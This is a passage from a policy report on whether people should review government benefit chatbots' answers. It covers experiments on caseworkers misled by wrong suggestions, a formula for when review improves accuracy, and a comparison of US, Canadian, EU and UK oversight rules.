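| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

Wrong suggestions halved the caseworkers' accuracy overall, and accuracy fell most on the easy questions. The control group answered three-quarters of these correctly, but caseworkers answered fewer than a third correctly after reading a wrong suggestion. Many of them would evidently have answered correctly on their own.

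They did worst on questions like the one about medical travel, where the answer depends on a client's circumstances. They got 33 per cent of these right unaided and 7 per cent right after a wrong suggestion. Each test contained only four such questions, so the figures are imprecise. But a sensible sorting rule would send these questions to a reviewer.

The caseworkers also could not tell good chatbots from bad ones, and followed both about equally often. Asked afterwards what share of the suggestions had been correct, they guessed 76 per cent on average. Their guesses were almost unrelated to the true share (the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). Caseworkers who had accepted most of the earlier suggestions were more likely to accept the next one, apparently more from habit than judgement.

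### When review improves the answers

Suppose that a chatbot gives the right answer with probability *p*, and that a reviewer has rescue rate *r* and spoil rate *s*. After review, the share of right answers is:

*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

The first part is the right answers that she leaves right, and the second is the wrong ones that she fixes. Review raises accuracy only if this total is greater than *p*, which simplifies to:

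(1 − *p*)*r* > *ps*

A chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones in every 1,000. If the reviewer changes 2 per cent of the right answers to wrong ones, she adds 18 errors. She must correct more than 18 of the 100 wrong answers before users benefit. At the same rate of reviewer error, a more accurate chatbot would require her to correct a larger share of the wrong answers.

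| Share of answers the chatbot gets right | Rescue rate that a reviewer with a 2% spoil rate must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 38% |
| 98% | 98% |

A reviewer who makes one right answer in fifty wrong is careful by most standards, but if the chatbot is already right 98 per cent of the time, she introduces almost as many errors as she could correct. An agency that improves its chatbot should therefore expect to review fewer types of answer or to need better reviewers.

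In the 35-question results, the rescue rate was 18.5 per cent. The spoil rate was 27.1 per cent, the share of answers that were wrong despite a right suggestion. If caseworkers like these checked a chatbot with *p* = 0.9, the result would be:

0.9 × 0.729 + 0.1 × 0.185 = 0.675

About 67 per cent of the checked answers would be right, compared with 90 per cent without review. At these rates, review would improve accuracy only if the chatbot was right less than about 41 per cent of the time.

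The rates also change the result of the earlier example of selective review, in which 12 reviewers read 1,500 flagged answers a day, 700 of them wrong. The reviewers would fix about 130 errors instead of 560, and they would create about 217. Users would receive roughly 1,090 wrong answers a day, compared with 1,000 without any reviewers. The review requirement would also make the answers look safer than they were.

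Gosciak and colleagues did not make this extrapolation, and 67 per cent is not a forecast for a real review desk. The caseworkers had to choose one of four or five options. A real reviewer who was unsure could leave the draft alone, ask a colleague or hold the answer back, so she would be less likely to replace a right answer with a guess. The researchers also asked the caseworkers not to use Google, chatbots or other tools, although many search Google daily at work. The caseworkers were generalists, and only about half of the questions resembled their normal work. More than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention check, though the results are much the same without them.

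Language models had also gone wrong on the 35 questions, so a chatbot would probably not be right 90 per cent of the time on them. The full test is a fairer basis for the calculation. Across all its questions, caseworkers who saw a right suggestion answered correctly about 79 per cent of the time. With that figure, the formula gives 73 per cent at *p* = 0.9. It fits the experiment well, since caseworkers whose chatbots were 80 to 93 per cent accurate scored 73.2 per cent. It is still unclear whether officials with a rulebook and a few minutes per answer would behave as the caseworkers did.

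The condition also counts every error equally, which is unfair to reviewers who concentrate on the expensive ones. If each rescued answer saved 2,500 on average and each spoiled answer cost 500, a reviewer with a 2 per cent spoil rate would need to rescue only 3.6 per cent of the wrong answers instead of 18 per cent. A reviewer with a 27.1 per cent spoil rate would still need to rescue 49 per cent. Weighting errors by their cost strengthens the case for review, but these caseworkers would still have failed the condition.

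### Unemployment specialists in Colorado

A trial with government specialists had a better result. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a tool for staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official sends them follow-up questions. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the official could edit, delete or add to.

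Eight officials produced 788 drafts for past cases in which the worker had quit, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Colleagues who normally audit the department's decisions then compared drafts for the same case, without knowing whether an official, the model or both had written each one.

The officials sent the model's draft unedited only 22 per cent of the time and discarded almost all of it in 1 per cent of cases. The auditors strongly preferred the edited drafts to the model's own, so the officials' review did improve the answers. Magesh and colleagues found little sign of automation bias and concluded that the officials were working well with the model.

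However, the trial was not designed to measure a rescue rate. A list of follow-up questions can be better or worse, but it is rarely right or wrong in the way a payment deadline is. Nobody inserted bad drafts to test whether the officials would notice. An official who improves a draft by rewriting a clumsy question might still overlook a false statement about the law. The department also chose the eight officials itself, partly based on interest and availability.

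Colorado and Los Angeles probably differed because the Colorado officials were already better than the model. Editors usually improve a text if they know more than its writer, but may well damage it if they know less. In Colorado, the auditors preferred what officials wrote alone to what the model wrote alone. In Los Angeles, caseworkers on their own scored 49 per cent, lower than even the worst version of the chatbot.

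An agency can find out which kind of reviewer it has by giving staff and the chatbot the same questions, as in the earlier hypothetical test, but this somewhat overstates how many errors reviewers would catch. In that test, staff correctly answered 14 of the 22 questions the chatbot got wrong, but they had not seen its answers. If reading a wrong draft halves their accuracy, as it did in Los Angeles, they would correct only about 7.

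The tool didn't measurably help Colorado's officials either. The auditors liked the officials' drafts about as much with the tool as without it, and the average time per case differed by only four seconds. Officials finished some simple cases faster but spent the saved time editing drafts for complicated ones. The Los Angeles caseworkers took about as long with suggestions (a median of 37 seconds per question) as without them (38 seconds). Staff did answer faster in Caddy's trial, so the saving may depend on how long staff would otherwise spend searching. An agency should time its own reviewers before assuming that checking a draft is quicker than answering the question.

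It should not rely on asking them. All eight officials in Colorado rated the tool useful, and half believed that it saved them time.

Two of the officials, whose work without the tool had been weaker than their colleagues', did benefit from it. They reported that it often suggested topics they might have missed, and the auditors strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool might therefore be most useful when an agency hires many inexperienced people quickly. This is plausible for drafting, but a new recruit who does better work with a chatbot's help may still be the person least able to notice its errors when reviewing its answers.

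### Doctors, pathologists and wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias, in which people act on wrong advice or overlook problems that the machine has not pointed out. The second is the greater danger when a chatbot leaves out a condition, because a draft that omits the payroll rule contains no false statement for a reviewer to catch. According to the same report, the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An agency has some control over all three.

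Most of the relevant trials come from medicine, and several have found the pattern seen in Los Angeles. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who used AI for a first or second opinion did better than doctors with conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI alone. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, the clinicians' accuracy fell, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

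*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's opinion in only 32 cases, or 0.6 per cent of all observations. In 12 of these, they had clearly adopted the AI's error. The 0.6 per cent figure is not a spoil rate, because the total includes cases where the AI was wrong and cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. But it suggests that specialists who can examine the evidence themselves need not be misled often. For a benefit reviewer, that evidence is the text of the rule and what the applicant has said about herself.

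### Choosing and training reviewers

These studies suggest several ways to help reviewers correct a larger share of wrong answers without making a larger share of right answers wrong. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and none of the studies described here tested any of them on answers to the public about an emergency programme.

| Practice | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Specialist reviewers | Indirect support from Colorado and from pathology, but no direct comparison with generalists |
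| Source passage beside the answer | Studied with doctors, who adopted more right advice but also resisted less wrong advice |
| Reviewer answers first | Tested in other fields, with conflicting results |
| Planted errors | Proposal only |
| Protected time | Proposal, with indirect support from Colorado |

It would be safer to choose specialist reviewers by testing them on the work itself than by relying on long experience or a government post. Years of experience made little difference to the Los Angeles caseworkers' scores, and the questions in that experiment came from errors that government eligibility workers had made. An agency could give each candidate 100 questions from its chatbot test with the chatbot's drafts, 30 of them wrong, and let them use the rulebook. A candidate who fixes 24 of the wrong drafts and damages 1 of the other 70 has a rescue rate of 80 per cent and a spoil rate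 of 1.4 per cent, and should make a good reviewer. One who fixes 24 but damages 14 should not, at least if the chatbot is normally right 90 per cent of the time, because she would fix 80 errors in every 1,000 answers and create 180.

Nobody is a specialist on the first day of a new scheme, but the agency could partly make up for this by giving each reviewer a narrow subject. Someone who checks only answers about payroll conditions will read the same page of rules many times that day and should know it well by the evening. A reviewer covering the whole scheme would still be looking things up a week later. The agency would also have fewer people to retrain when the payroll rule changes.

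Training should tell reviewers where this chatbot goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping people form accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy for automation bias. The Los Angeles caseworkers could not judge a chatbot's accuracy for themselves, so reviewers need figures from the agency's tests, separated by type of question. For example, if a reviewer is told that the chatbot gets the closing date right 99 times in 100 but leaves out the payroll condition one time in 12, she knows to check for the payroll condition.

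A general warning that AI makes mistakes may do harm. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found limited evidence for such warnings, and that they may also reduce people's trust in correct suggestions. When a chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time, a small increase in the spoil rate can cancel a much larger increase in the rescue rate. If a warning raised the rescue rate by 5 percentage points and the spoil rate by 1 point, then in every 1,000 answers reviewers would fix 5 more of the 100 wrong ones and introduce errors into 9 more of the 900 correct ones.

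### What the reviewer sees on the screen

Most designers would put the official rule next to the chatbot's answer so that the reviewer can compare them. Gosciak and colleagues recommend exploring this, but the suggestions in their experiment did not include quotations, and they are still studying whether quotations improve accuracy. The argument for showing the rule is that reviewers are more likely to check an answer when checking is easy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of software security, cites research in which explanations made people rely too much on AI in some settings but reduced over-reliance when verifying the answer was easier than working it out alone.

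Reviewers may be less likely to catch a wrong answer when they think a cited source supports it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on medical questions, first alone and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the model. Where doctor and model had disagreed, doctors who judged that a cited source supported the model's answer adopted right advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without a supporting source. But they resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent without one.

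Taken at face value, these rates mean that a supporting source improves the outcome only if the model is right in more than about 57 per cent of disagreements. But the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random. The doctors decided for themselves whether a source was supportive, and people naturally follow sources they find convincing. So the study does not prove that sources cause people to accept errors, but an agency would be unwise to assume that a link or quotation alone protects against them.

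One way to keep the rule from making the draft answer look more convincing than it should is to show the rule first. The reviewer sees the café owner's question, "Can I get this loan if I started trading in January?", beside the two conditions, on trading and on payroll. She marks each condition as met, not met or unknown. Here she marks trading as met and payroll as unknown. The screen then shows the draft, "Since you started trading in January, you are eligible." Because she has just recorded that nobody knows whether the café has an employee, she is likely to notice that the draft leaves out the payroll condition. If she had read the draft first, the quotation about trading on 15 February would have seemed to confirm it.

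Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice is a form of cognitive forcing. The research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance on such advice. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a controlled trial in which it did not reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning. The two findings may concern different problems, since doctors can reason badly even without a machine's advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. On balance, the method is promising enough to test on a few reviewers before an agency designs all its review screens around it.

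The method's main drawback is that it takes longer, because the reviewer has to answer the question as well as read the draft. But it shows the agency which answers are doubtful. In the earlier invented test of 200 questions, the chatbot and the staff were both right on 160, and exactly one of them was right on 32. If a senior colleague settled those 32 disagreements correctly, at least 192 of the 200 answers would be right, compared with 178 from the chatbot alone. She would have to read only those 32, plus any of the other 8 on which the chatbot and the staff gave different wrong answers. The method cannot catch an error when both make the same mistake.

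The screen should also let the reviewer catch a wrong passage. If the chatbot has retrieved the page for the wrong scheme, a reviewer who sees only that page may approve an accurate summary of it. The scheme's name and the date of the last update should appear above the passage, and the reviewer should be able to search the rules herself. She also needs an "I'm not sure" button that lets her pass the question to a colleague instead of approving or rewriting the draft. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had no such option, and some of the right answers they lost were probably guesses.

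### Planted errors and protected time

A reviewer checking a good chatbot's answers will go long stretches without seeing an error. At three minutes per answer, she reads 130 answers in a 6.5-hour day. If the chatbot is right 98 per cent of the time, on average fewer than three of them contain an error, and her attention is likely to drift. An agency could keep her in practice by planting errors in her queue. These should be real mistakes from the agency's own tests, such as a missing payroll condition or last month's closing date, because absurd errors would be too easy to find. No applicant should be waiting for the answer to a planted question, and the software must prevent planted drafts from leaving the queue.

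Checking four planted errors a day would take each reviewer about 12 minutes. A team of 12 would see 240 in a five-day week. If they caught 192, the team's rescue rate would be 80 per cent, with a margin of about 5 points either way. One reviewer would see only 20 a week, which is too few to judge her by. If she caught 16, her true rate could be between 56 and 94 per cent.

The agency should tell reviewers that it plants errors, and show them the same day which ones they missed, so that they learn from them. The exercise must also include answers that experts have confirmed as correct. If reviewers knew that their manager counted only missed errors, they would have a reason to change anything that looked slightly odd, and they would spoil more correct answers. If they are accountable for both kinds of mistake, they have a reason to look up the rule before they edit.

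Catching errors takes time, and a daily quota discourages reviewers from taking it. Suppose a reviewer has half an hour for ten answers. If one needs ten minutes, she has just over two minutes for each of the others. If two need ten minutes, she has 75 seconds for each of the remaining eight, and the obvious way to catch up is to approve them. Managers could avoid this by setting fixed hours for checking and letting the number of answers vary.

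The Colorado trial offers some indirect evidence that time matters. The auditors compared what officials wrote without the tool in the trial with what the department had originally sent in the same cases. They preferred the trial version 56 per cent of the time and the original only 26 per cent. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the officials in the trial may have been more expert than average, taken more care because they were in a trial, or benefited from a clear layout and the absence of a backlog. The trial can't separate these explanations, but in an emergency the backlog would return.

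When it does, managers will be tempted to cut the time per answer. If the queue doubles and they halve the time to 90 seconds, the figures will still count every answer as checked. But a reviewer who approves every draft has a rescue rate of zero, and the café owner will have waited for nothing. The agency would do better to keep the three minutes and send reviewers fewer answers, first removing those that staff can replace with approved text.

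## What existing laws and policies require

Most of the rules that apply to benefit-information chatbots neither require nor prohibit these practices. The rules differ in whether they cover information as well as determinations, whether a person must act before anyone uses the software's answer, who that person must be, and what happens if the agency breaks the rule. Only one of the rules discussed below, from US unemployment insurance, clearly requires a person to answer when someone asks about their own eligibility.

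### Who may advise an unemployment claimant

Early state unemployment offices sometimes paid claimants weeks late, and critics blamed political appointments. According to Ho and colleagues, this is why Congress required states in 1939 to run the programme with merit staff. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 12-01, Change 2* (2021) lists the tasks currently reserved for these staff. They must make determinations, analyse the facts needed for them, advise claimants about eligibility based on their "specific circumstances", and directly supervise anyone who does this work. The department lists the letter as active, with no end date.

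Suppose the café owner lays off a waiter, who contacts the state unemployment agency. The letter would divide his questions as follows.

| What the waiter asks | Who may answer |
|---|---|
| "How do I claim?" | A contractor or merit staff |
| "Why is my payment late?" | A contractor or merit staff, using his file |
| "I earned $7,000 last year. Is that enough?" | Merit staff only |

Contractors may give claimants some personal information, but not advice about their eligibility. A contractor may tell a waiter, for example, that a public holiday has delayed his payment. If he asks whether he earned enough to qualify, the contractor may point him to the agency's leaflets but must pass any discussion of his own eligibility to merit staff.

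Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring human review of chatbot answers. It covers conversations before any determination, and it requires a person to give the advice, not just to be available afterwards. But whether workers qualify depends on how the state hired them, not on how well they catch mistakes. New recruits that states put on the phones also count as merit staff.

The Department of Labor applies the rule when it certifies a state's unemployment law, and the state needs that certification to receive federal money for running the programme. Withholding the money from a state that breaks the rule is a severe penalty, but it is hard to use because it would hurt the claimants the rule protects. The letter sets no smaller fine, and it gives the waiter no remedy if a chatbot misadvises him.

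The rule is also limited to unemployment insurance. The letter updates U.S. Department of Labor guidance from 2000 that applies only to outsourcing work in that programme. If the café owner asks the SBA's chatbot about a relief loan, the letter does not require a person to answer her.

### Did Indiana's chatbot cross the line?

Ho and colleagues think Indiana's generative chatbot seems to have broken the merit-staff rule when it told a claimant that her earnings met the first two requirements. The letter supports an important part of their argument, because it requires states to classify work by its function and not by the title of whoever does it. A human contractor who gave the same reply would clearly have broken the rule, and it is hard to see why the rule should be looser for a contractor's software than for its employees.

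Indiana could offer a reasonable defence. The letter was written for contractors and never mentions chatbots. It also lets states outsource automated data processing that involves no discretion, and comparing $7,000 with a fixed threshold involves none. The department's 2012 handbook also acknowledges that some states let software make certain determinations, as long as the facts "lead to only one conclusion". If software may decide an easy claim, it seems odd that it may not tell the claimant the likely outcome. Ho and colleagues cite the handbook as an example of contradictions in federal guidance on automation.

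The case against Indiana is still stronger. The letter's exception for data processing does not cover work that affects eligibility decisions, and its rule on personal advice has no exception for easy cases. The letter is also more recent than the handbook and stricter about software, since it bans automated determinations of fraud and overpayment. Ho and colleagues think this ban was probably a response to failures such as Michigan's fraud detection system, which accused nearly 40,000 people and was wrong about 93 per cent of them. However, the chatbot told the claimant only that she met two requirements, not that she would be paid, so a court or the department might treat its reply as a borderline case.

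Indiana could avoid the problem in two ways. The chatbot could state the earnings rule and let the claimant compare it with her own figures, as a leaflet does. Or merit staff could check every personal answer before the chatbot sends it. The letter allows contractors to use some discretion if merit staff have final approval, so a merit employee who reads a draft, can change it and decides whether to release it is probably giving the advice herself. That is much harder to argue if she approves every draft unread. A disclaimer would not help much, because it doesn't change what the chatbot does.

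Indiana has to follow the department's current rule, even though merit staff might not give claimants better answers than the chatbot. Nobody has published figures on the quality of staff answers, and this uncertainty may be a good reason for the department to change the rule.

### Staffing rules that loosen in an emergency

Congress relaxed the merit staffing rule in the last major emergency. The CARES Act of March 2020 let states depart from it until the end of that year, and a later law extended the period to 14 March 2021. The Department of Labor told states they had "maximum flexibility" to use other staff to process claims and even to handle appeals.

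The exemption covered temporary staff, rehired retirees and "other temporary actions to quickly process applications and claims". It is unclear whether a chatbot that gives personal advice would have qualified, because Congress evidently had human workers in mind. But a state that launched a chatbot like Indiana's in May 2020 would have had a better legal argument than Indiana had in 2025, even though the rules were newer then and mistakes were more likely.

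Food assistance has a similar exception. SNAP regulations allow only merit staff to interview applicants and certify them for benefits, but Ho and colleagues note that the regulations exempt the certification of disaster victims. Both exceptions have good reasons, since agencies could not hire or train enough people during the pandemic. But they leave an emergency programme with less protection than the corresponding ordinary benefit, unless its designers add their own requirement.

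### Food assistance and the Agriculture Department

The merit-staff rule for SNAP is narrower than the one for unemployment insurance because Congress applied it to certification rather than the whole programme. In 2010, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) generally reserved all contact with clients for merit staff. In 2017, it let other call-centre workers give people information about their cases, and in 2020 it let them screen callers for eligibility if it had approved the arrangement. So a contractor who tells a caller "You seem to qualify" may be acting legally in SNAP but illegally in unemployment insurance.

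For chatbots, USDA relies mostly on notice from states. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) requires states to notify the service of major changes, and its examples include two chatbots. One, in Kentucky, answers questions about how to apply, application status and benefit amounts. The other, in Ohio, answers general questions about case status, benefit amounts and eligibility. A state needs advance approval for AI that is not among the listed examples. It must explain how the technology will affect access to the programme and the duties of merit staff, and how it will monitor accuracy.

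The memo doesn't make clear whether a new generative chatbot needs approval or only notice. The more natural reading is that it needs approval, because a language model that composes its own answers is a different technology and the memo cites the risk of errors in eligibility decisions as a reason for requiring approval. A state could still argue that its chatbot resembles Ohio's and that notice is enough. Either way, federal officials look at the system as a whole, through the state's notices, requests and reports. The memo does not require anyone to check the answer that a particular applicant receives.

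USDA's *Framework for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) deals more directly with wrong answers. It advises agencies that run nutrition programmes and sorts uses of AI by their risk to people's rights and safety. Software that recommends eligibility decisions is in the highest category, even if a caseworker makes the final decision. Public chatbots are in the next category, which covers uses that may affect people's rights, depending on how agencies use them. The dangers listed include "leading eligible populations to believe they are ineligible for public benefits", the same wrong "no" that costs the café owner her grant. The framework says states should report such chatbots and assess the risk, but it does not tell them to have a person check each answer.

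Under the framework, an agency's use of AI to translate a notice explaining who is eligible is presumed to affect people's rights if no human translator checks the translation. There is no such presumption when a generative chatbot explains the same eligibility rules in English. This difference is hard to justify from the reader's point of view, because a missing condition does the same harm in either case. The likely reason is that a translated notice is a finished document that somebody can check once, whereas a chatbot may write thousands of different answers a day.

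The framework is also unusually specific about the people who oversee an AI system. Reviewers should know how the system works and which errors to look for, have a manageable workload and be able to overrule it. Someone who uses software to calculate benefits should be able to do the calculation without it. The Los Angeles caseworkers, who answered only about half of the test questions correctly on their own, would probably not have met this standard. If reviewers are accepting the software's output without checking it properly, the agency should stop using it until it has redesigned the process and retrained the reviewers.

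For adverse decisions, such as refusing or cutting a benefit, the framework says a trained person should approve each recommendation individually. Confirming that a batch of cases has run does not count. This is much closer to requiring review of every determination than of every answer. The framework also recommends letting people choose a human instead of a chatbot wherever practicable, without a disproportionate wait.

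The framework may carry less weight now, because USDA wrote it in response to President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The SNAP memo also reflects the change in policy. The original version, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2024), cited the order as one reason for deciding which technologies needed approval. The revision a year later dropped that reference and listed "responsible innovation" and "supporting American workers" among its considerations. It kept the approval procedure, so the revocation did not remove every safeguard that had drawn on the order.

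The framework was mostly advice from the start. It did not change existing legal duties, and individual programmes were expected to issue their own binding rules. The revised memo includes a notice that USDA guidance generally lacks the force of law and that the department may not rely on guidance missing from its official portal. A state can still use the framework as a sensible description of a competent reviewer, but would be unwise to argue in court that the framework requires one.

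### What binds federal agencies

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued M-25-21 to replace the memorandum from which USDA had taken its definitions. The new memorandum applies to federal agencies, so it covers the SBA but not a state unemployment office. Agencies must apply minimum safeguards, including human oversight, to "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's access to government services. An agency that does not apply the safeguards must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

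Software that refuses the café owner's loan application would easily meet this definition. It is less clear whether a chatbot that wrongly tells her not to apply would. The effect on her is just as great, and the older definition, which USDA's framework reproduces, explicitly included effects on people's ability to apply for critical services. But the agency has not made a decision about her, since she herself decided not to apply based on what the chatbot told her.

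An agency could therefore avoid the extra work by classifying the chatbot as a source of information. That reading would be legally defensible, but it would deny the protections of high-impact classification to the people who lose most from a wrong answer. If the agency did classify the chatbot as high-impact, it would have to provide oversight suited to the use, but a person would not necessarily have to read each reply before the user does. Testing, monitoring and the power to switch the chatbot off might be enough.

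### California's notice and the route to a person

California's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (SB 896, 2024) applies when a state agency or department uses generative AI to communicate directly with a person about government services and benefits. A chatbot must display a notice throughout the conversation that generative AI is producing the replies. In a phone call, the notice must come at both the start and the end. The agency must also explain how to contact a human employee, or link to a page that does.

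The act covers information as well as determinations, and it would apply to a state's emergency grants without any special wording. But it doesn't require anyone to check an answer before the user gets it. It also sets no standard for the employee, who doesn't have to know the scheme, see the conversation or reply within a certain time. The agency has complied even if the café owner follows the link at nine in the evening and finds a phone line that opens at eight the next morning.

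This amounts to a right to be transferred to a person on request, which helps only users who already suspect a mistake. The notice might make some users more careful, but it might also make them doubt correct answers, because it is identical on every reply, whether or not the reply is risky.

The act's definition of generative AI also excludes rule-based chatbots that print old answers, so the act would not require a warning on a notice like the one New Jersey's chatbot kept displaying long after the pandemic benefits had ended. State agencies should obey the act anyway, but it sets no penalty for those that don't and gives users such as the café owner no way to claim compensation.

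### New York, Canada and the European Union

New York's LOADinG Act, which became law in December 2024, originally barred state agencies from using automated decision-making systems to deliver public assistance unless another law authorised the system and people kept it under meaningful review. Those people had to understand the system's limitations and have the power to change its decisions. A 2025 amendment shifted the act towards disclosing automated hiring tools and keeping an inventory of the state's AI systems, so the original requirement may no longer apply to benefits. An agency should check the current text before citing that requirement.

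Even the original wording fit chatbots poorly. It covered software that automates, supports or replaces human decision-making, and a chatbot that explains a grant to an applicant does not obviously do any of these things for the agency. "Meaningful human review" could also mean supervising the system as a whole. A lawyer for the café owner could argue that a chatbot's "no" replaces an official's decision, but that reading would stretch the text.

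Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is more explicit about when a person must decide. It applies when a federal institution uses software to make an administrative decision about a client, or an assessment related to one. Institutions rate each system's impact on a four-level scale. The software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. If an institution does not comply, the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued the directive, can use its powers over federal administration. The directive does not provide compensation to claimants.

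The directive would have applied if software had refused a photographer's application for CERB, but probably not if a chatbot had told her that a gross income of $5,000 was enough, because the chatbot would have been giving information rather than assessing her claim. Information of this kind, which confused gross income with net income, left thousands of people with debts.

The EU AI Act has separate provisions for benefit decisions and for chatbots. It classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities are meant to use it to assess people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim that assistance. This category concerns natural persons, so it would not cover a grant to a company. It is uncertain whether business support for a self-employed café owner counts as essential assistance.

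The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is running, which includes being aware of automation bias and being able to disregard the system's output or stop it. The public body must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the act does not require them to approve every result. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, however, at least two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU legislators evidently chose not to require this kind of prior review for benefits.

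A chatbot arguably evaluates eligibility if it asks the café owner when she started trading and whether she has employees, then tells her that she qualifies, even though an official will decide later. A chatbot that only recites the rules does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. Much depends on the provider's stated purpose for the system, so a provider could reduce its duties by stating that the chatbot only gives information. That claim would be less persuasive if the chatbot kept telling people whether they qualified.

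These duties will not apply to benefit systems until 2 December 2027, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, has applied since 2 August 2026. A relief scheme that opened this winter would therefore have to label its chatbot but would not yet have to meet the AI Act's standard of human oversight. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties, but each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

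### Advice written for chatbots

Two pieces of official advice deal with chatbots directly, and neither recommends having a person read every answer before it is sent. The UK government's AI Playbook, published in 2025, tells departments to keep meaningful human control over AI. Where a chatbot replies too quickly for a person to check each answer, departments should exercise that control at other stages, by testing the chatbot thoroughly before launch and checking it regularly afterwards. GOV.UK Chat follows roughly this approach.

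The Playbook's advice is sensible for routine questions, but it treats a chatbot's speed as fixed, when an agency can choose to hold only the personal questions for a reviewer. The Playbook sets no penalty for departments that ignore it, and a department that follows it can reasonably claim to have human control even though no one sees the answers before the public does.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to government procedures, addressed automated legal guidance in its Recommendation 2022-3. Blank and Osofsky, who developed the idea of "simplexity", wrote the study for it. The conference advised agencies to keep their tools up to date, explain the tools' limits and let users contact a person. It also suggested that agencies consider whether to protect people from penalties if they relied on a tool in good faith.

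That protection would help a café owner who received money after a chatbot wrongly told her she was eligible, at least if the agency tried to penalise her for claiming it. It would not help an owner who lost a grant after the chatbot wrongly told her she was ineligible, because she faces no penalty. The recommendation also dates from June 2022, before governments began using generative chatbots widely, and agencies are free to disregard it.

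### The rules compared

| Rule | Does it cover chatbot information? | Must a person act before anyone uses the answer? | Who qualifies? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment letter | Yes, if it is advice on a claimant's own eligibility | Yes, for that advice | Merit staff | The state's federal certification is at risk |
| SNAP rules and 2025 memo | States must notify USDA or seek approval | Only for interviews and certification | Merit staff | The memo states no penalty |
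| USDA framework, 2024 | Yes, as a possible risk to rights | Only for adverse decisions | A trained person who can overrule the software | None, and its status is doubtful |
| M-25-21 | Only if the answer is a principal basis for a decision or action | Not for every answer | Trained staff | The agency must stop using the system or get a waiver |
| LOADinG Act, as first enacted | Probably not | Not clearly for every result | A trained person who can change the decision | No stated fine |
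| California's SB 896 | Yes, if generative AI writes it | No | Any human employee, on request | No stated penalty |
| EU AI Act, benefit systems | Only if the chatbot evaluates eligibility | Not for every answer | Competent, trained people with authority | Fines, if national law allows them |
| EU AI Act, chatbot disclosure | Yes | No | Nobody | Fines, if national law allows them |
| Canada's directive | Probably not, if it is general | Only for decisions with a higher impact | An official | Treasury Board measures |
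| UK AI Playbook | Yes | No, if replies are too fast | People who test and monitor the chatbot | None |
| US Administrative Conference | Yes | No | Staff whom users can contact | None |

The rules that require a person to act before a result takes effect nearly always apply to determinations. For chatbot information, the rules mostly require a label, a phone number, or testing and monitoring. The unemployment letter is the only item in the table that allows only a person to give personal advice, and it was written when the adviser was likely to be a contractor on the phone.

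The law does not reliably protect people from automated determinations. Canada lets software make lower-impact decisions alone, the Department of Labor's handbook allows some automated determinations, and human oversight in the EU does not require a person to approve each case. General duties such as anti-discrimination law still apply to chatbot information, but none of the rules discussed here would clearly require anyone to check a generative chatbot's answer about an emergency business loan before the business owner received it.

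Suppose two café owners meet every condition of a relief scheme, but software makes the same mistake about both of their payrolls. The first has applied, and the software recommends refusing her. If USDA's framework covered the scheme, a trained official would have to check that recommendation, and she would get an explanation and could appeal. The second asks the chatbot before applying, and it tells her she does not qualify. Under California's act, she would get a notice that AI wrote the answer and a link to a phone number. She loses the same amount of money as the first owner would if refused, but the mistake is much less likely to be found.

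There is a reasonable argument for treating determinations and chat replies differently. A determination binds the applicant, but she can ignore a chat reply and apply anyway. Requiring a person to approve all official information would also be unreasonable if it stopped an agency from telling people its opening hours. But the argument depends on people knowing that they can ignore the reply, and it is weakest when the reply applies the rules to someone's own facts. The unemployment letter already distinguishes such replies from general information, so legislators would not have to invent the distinction for emergency programmes.

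The boundary may also move as chatbots start to handle applications. If America.gov takes applications in 2027 as planned, the café owner might give her trading date to a chatbot that tells her whether she qualifies and fills in the form. If the agency then uses the chatbot's assessment to decide her claim, M-25-21 would probably apply to that assessment. If the chatbot's answer leads her to give up before she submits anything, the agency could still say it had only given her information.

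## Writing the requirement and justifying it

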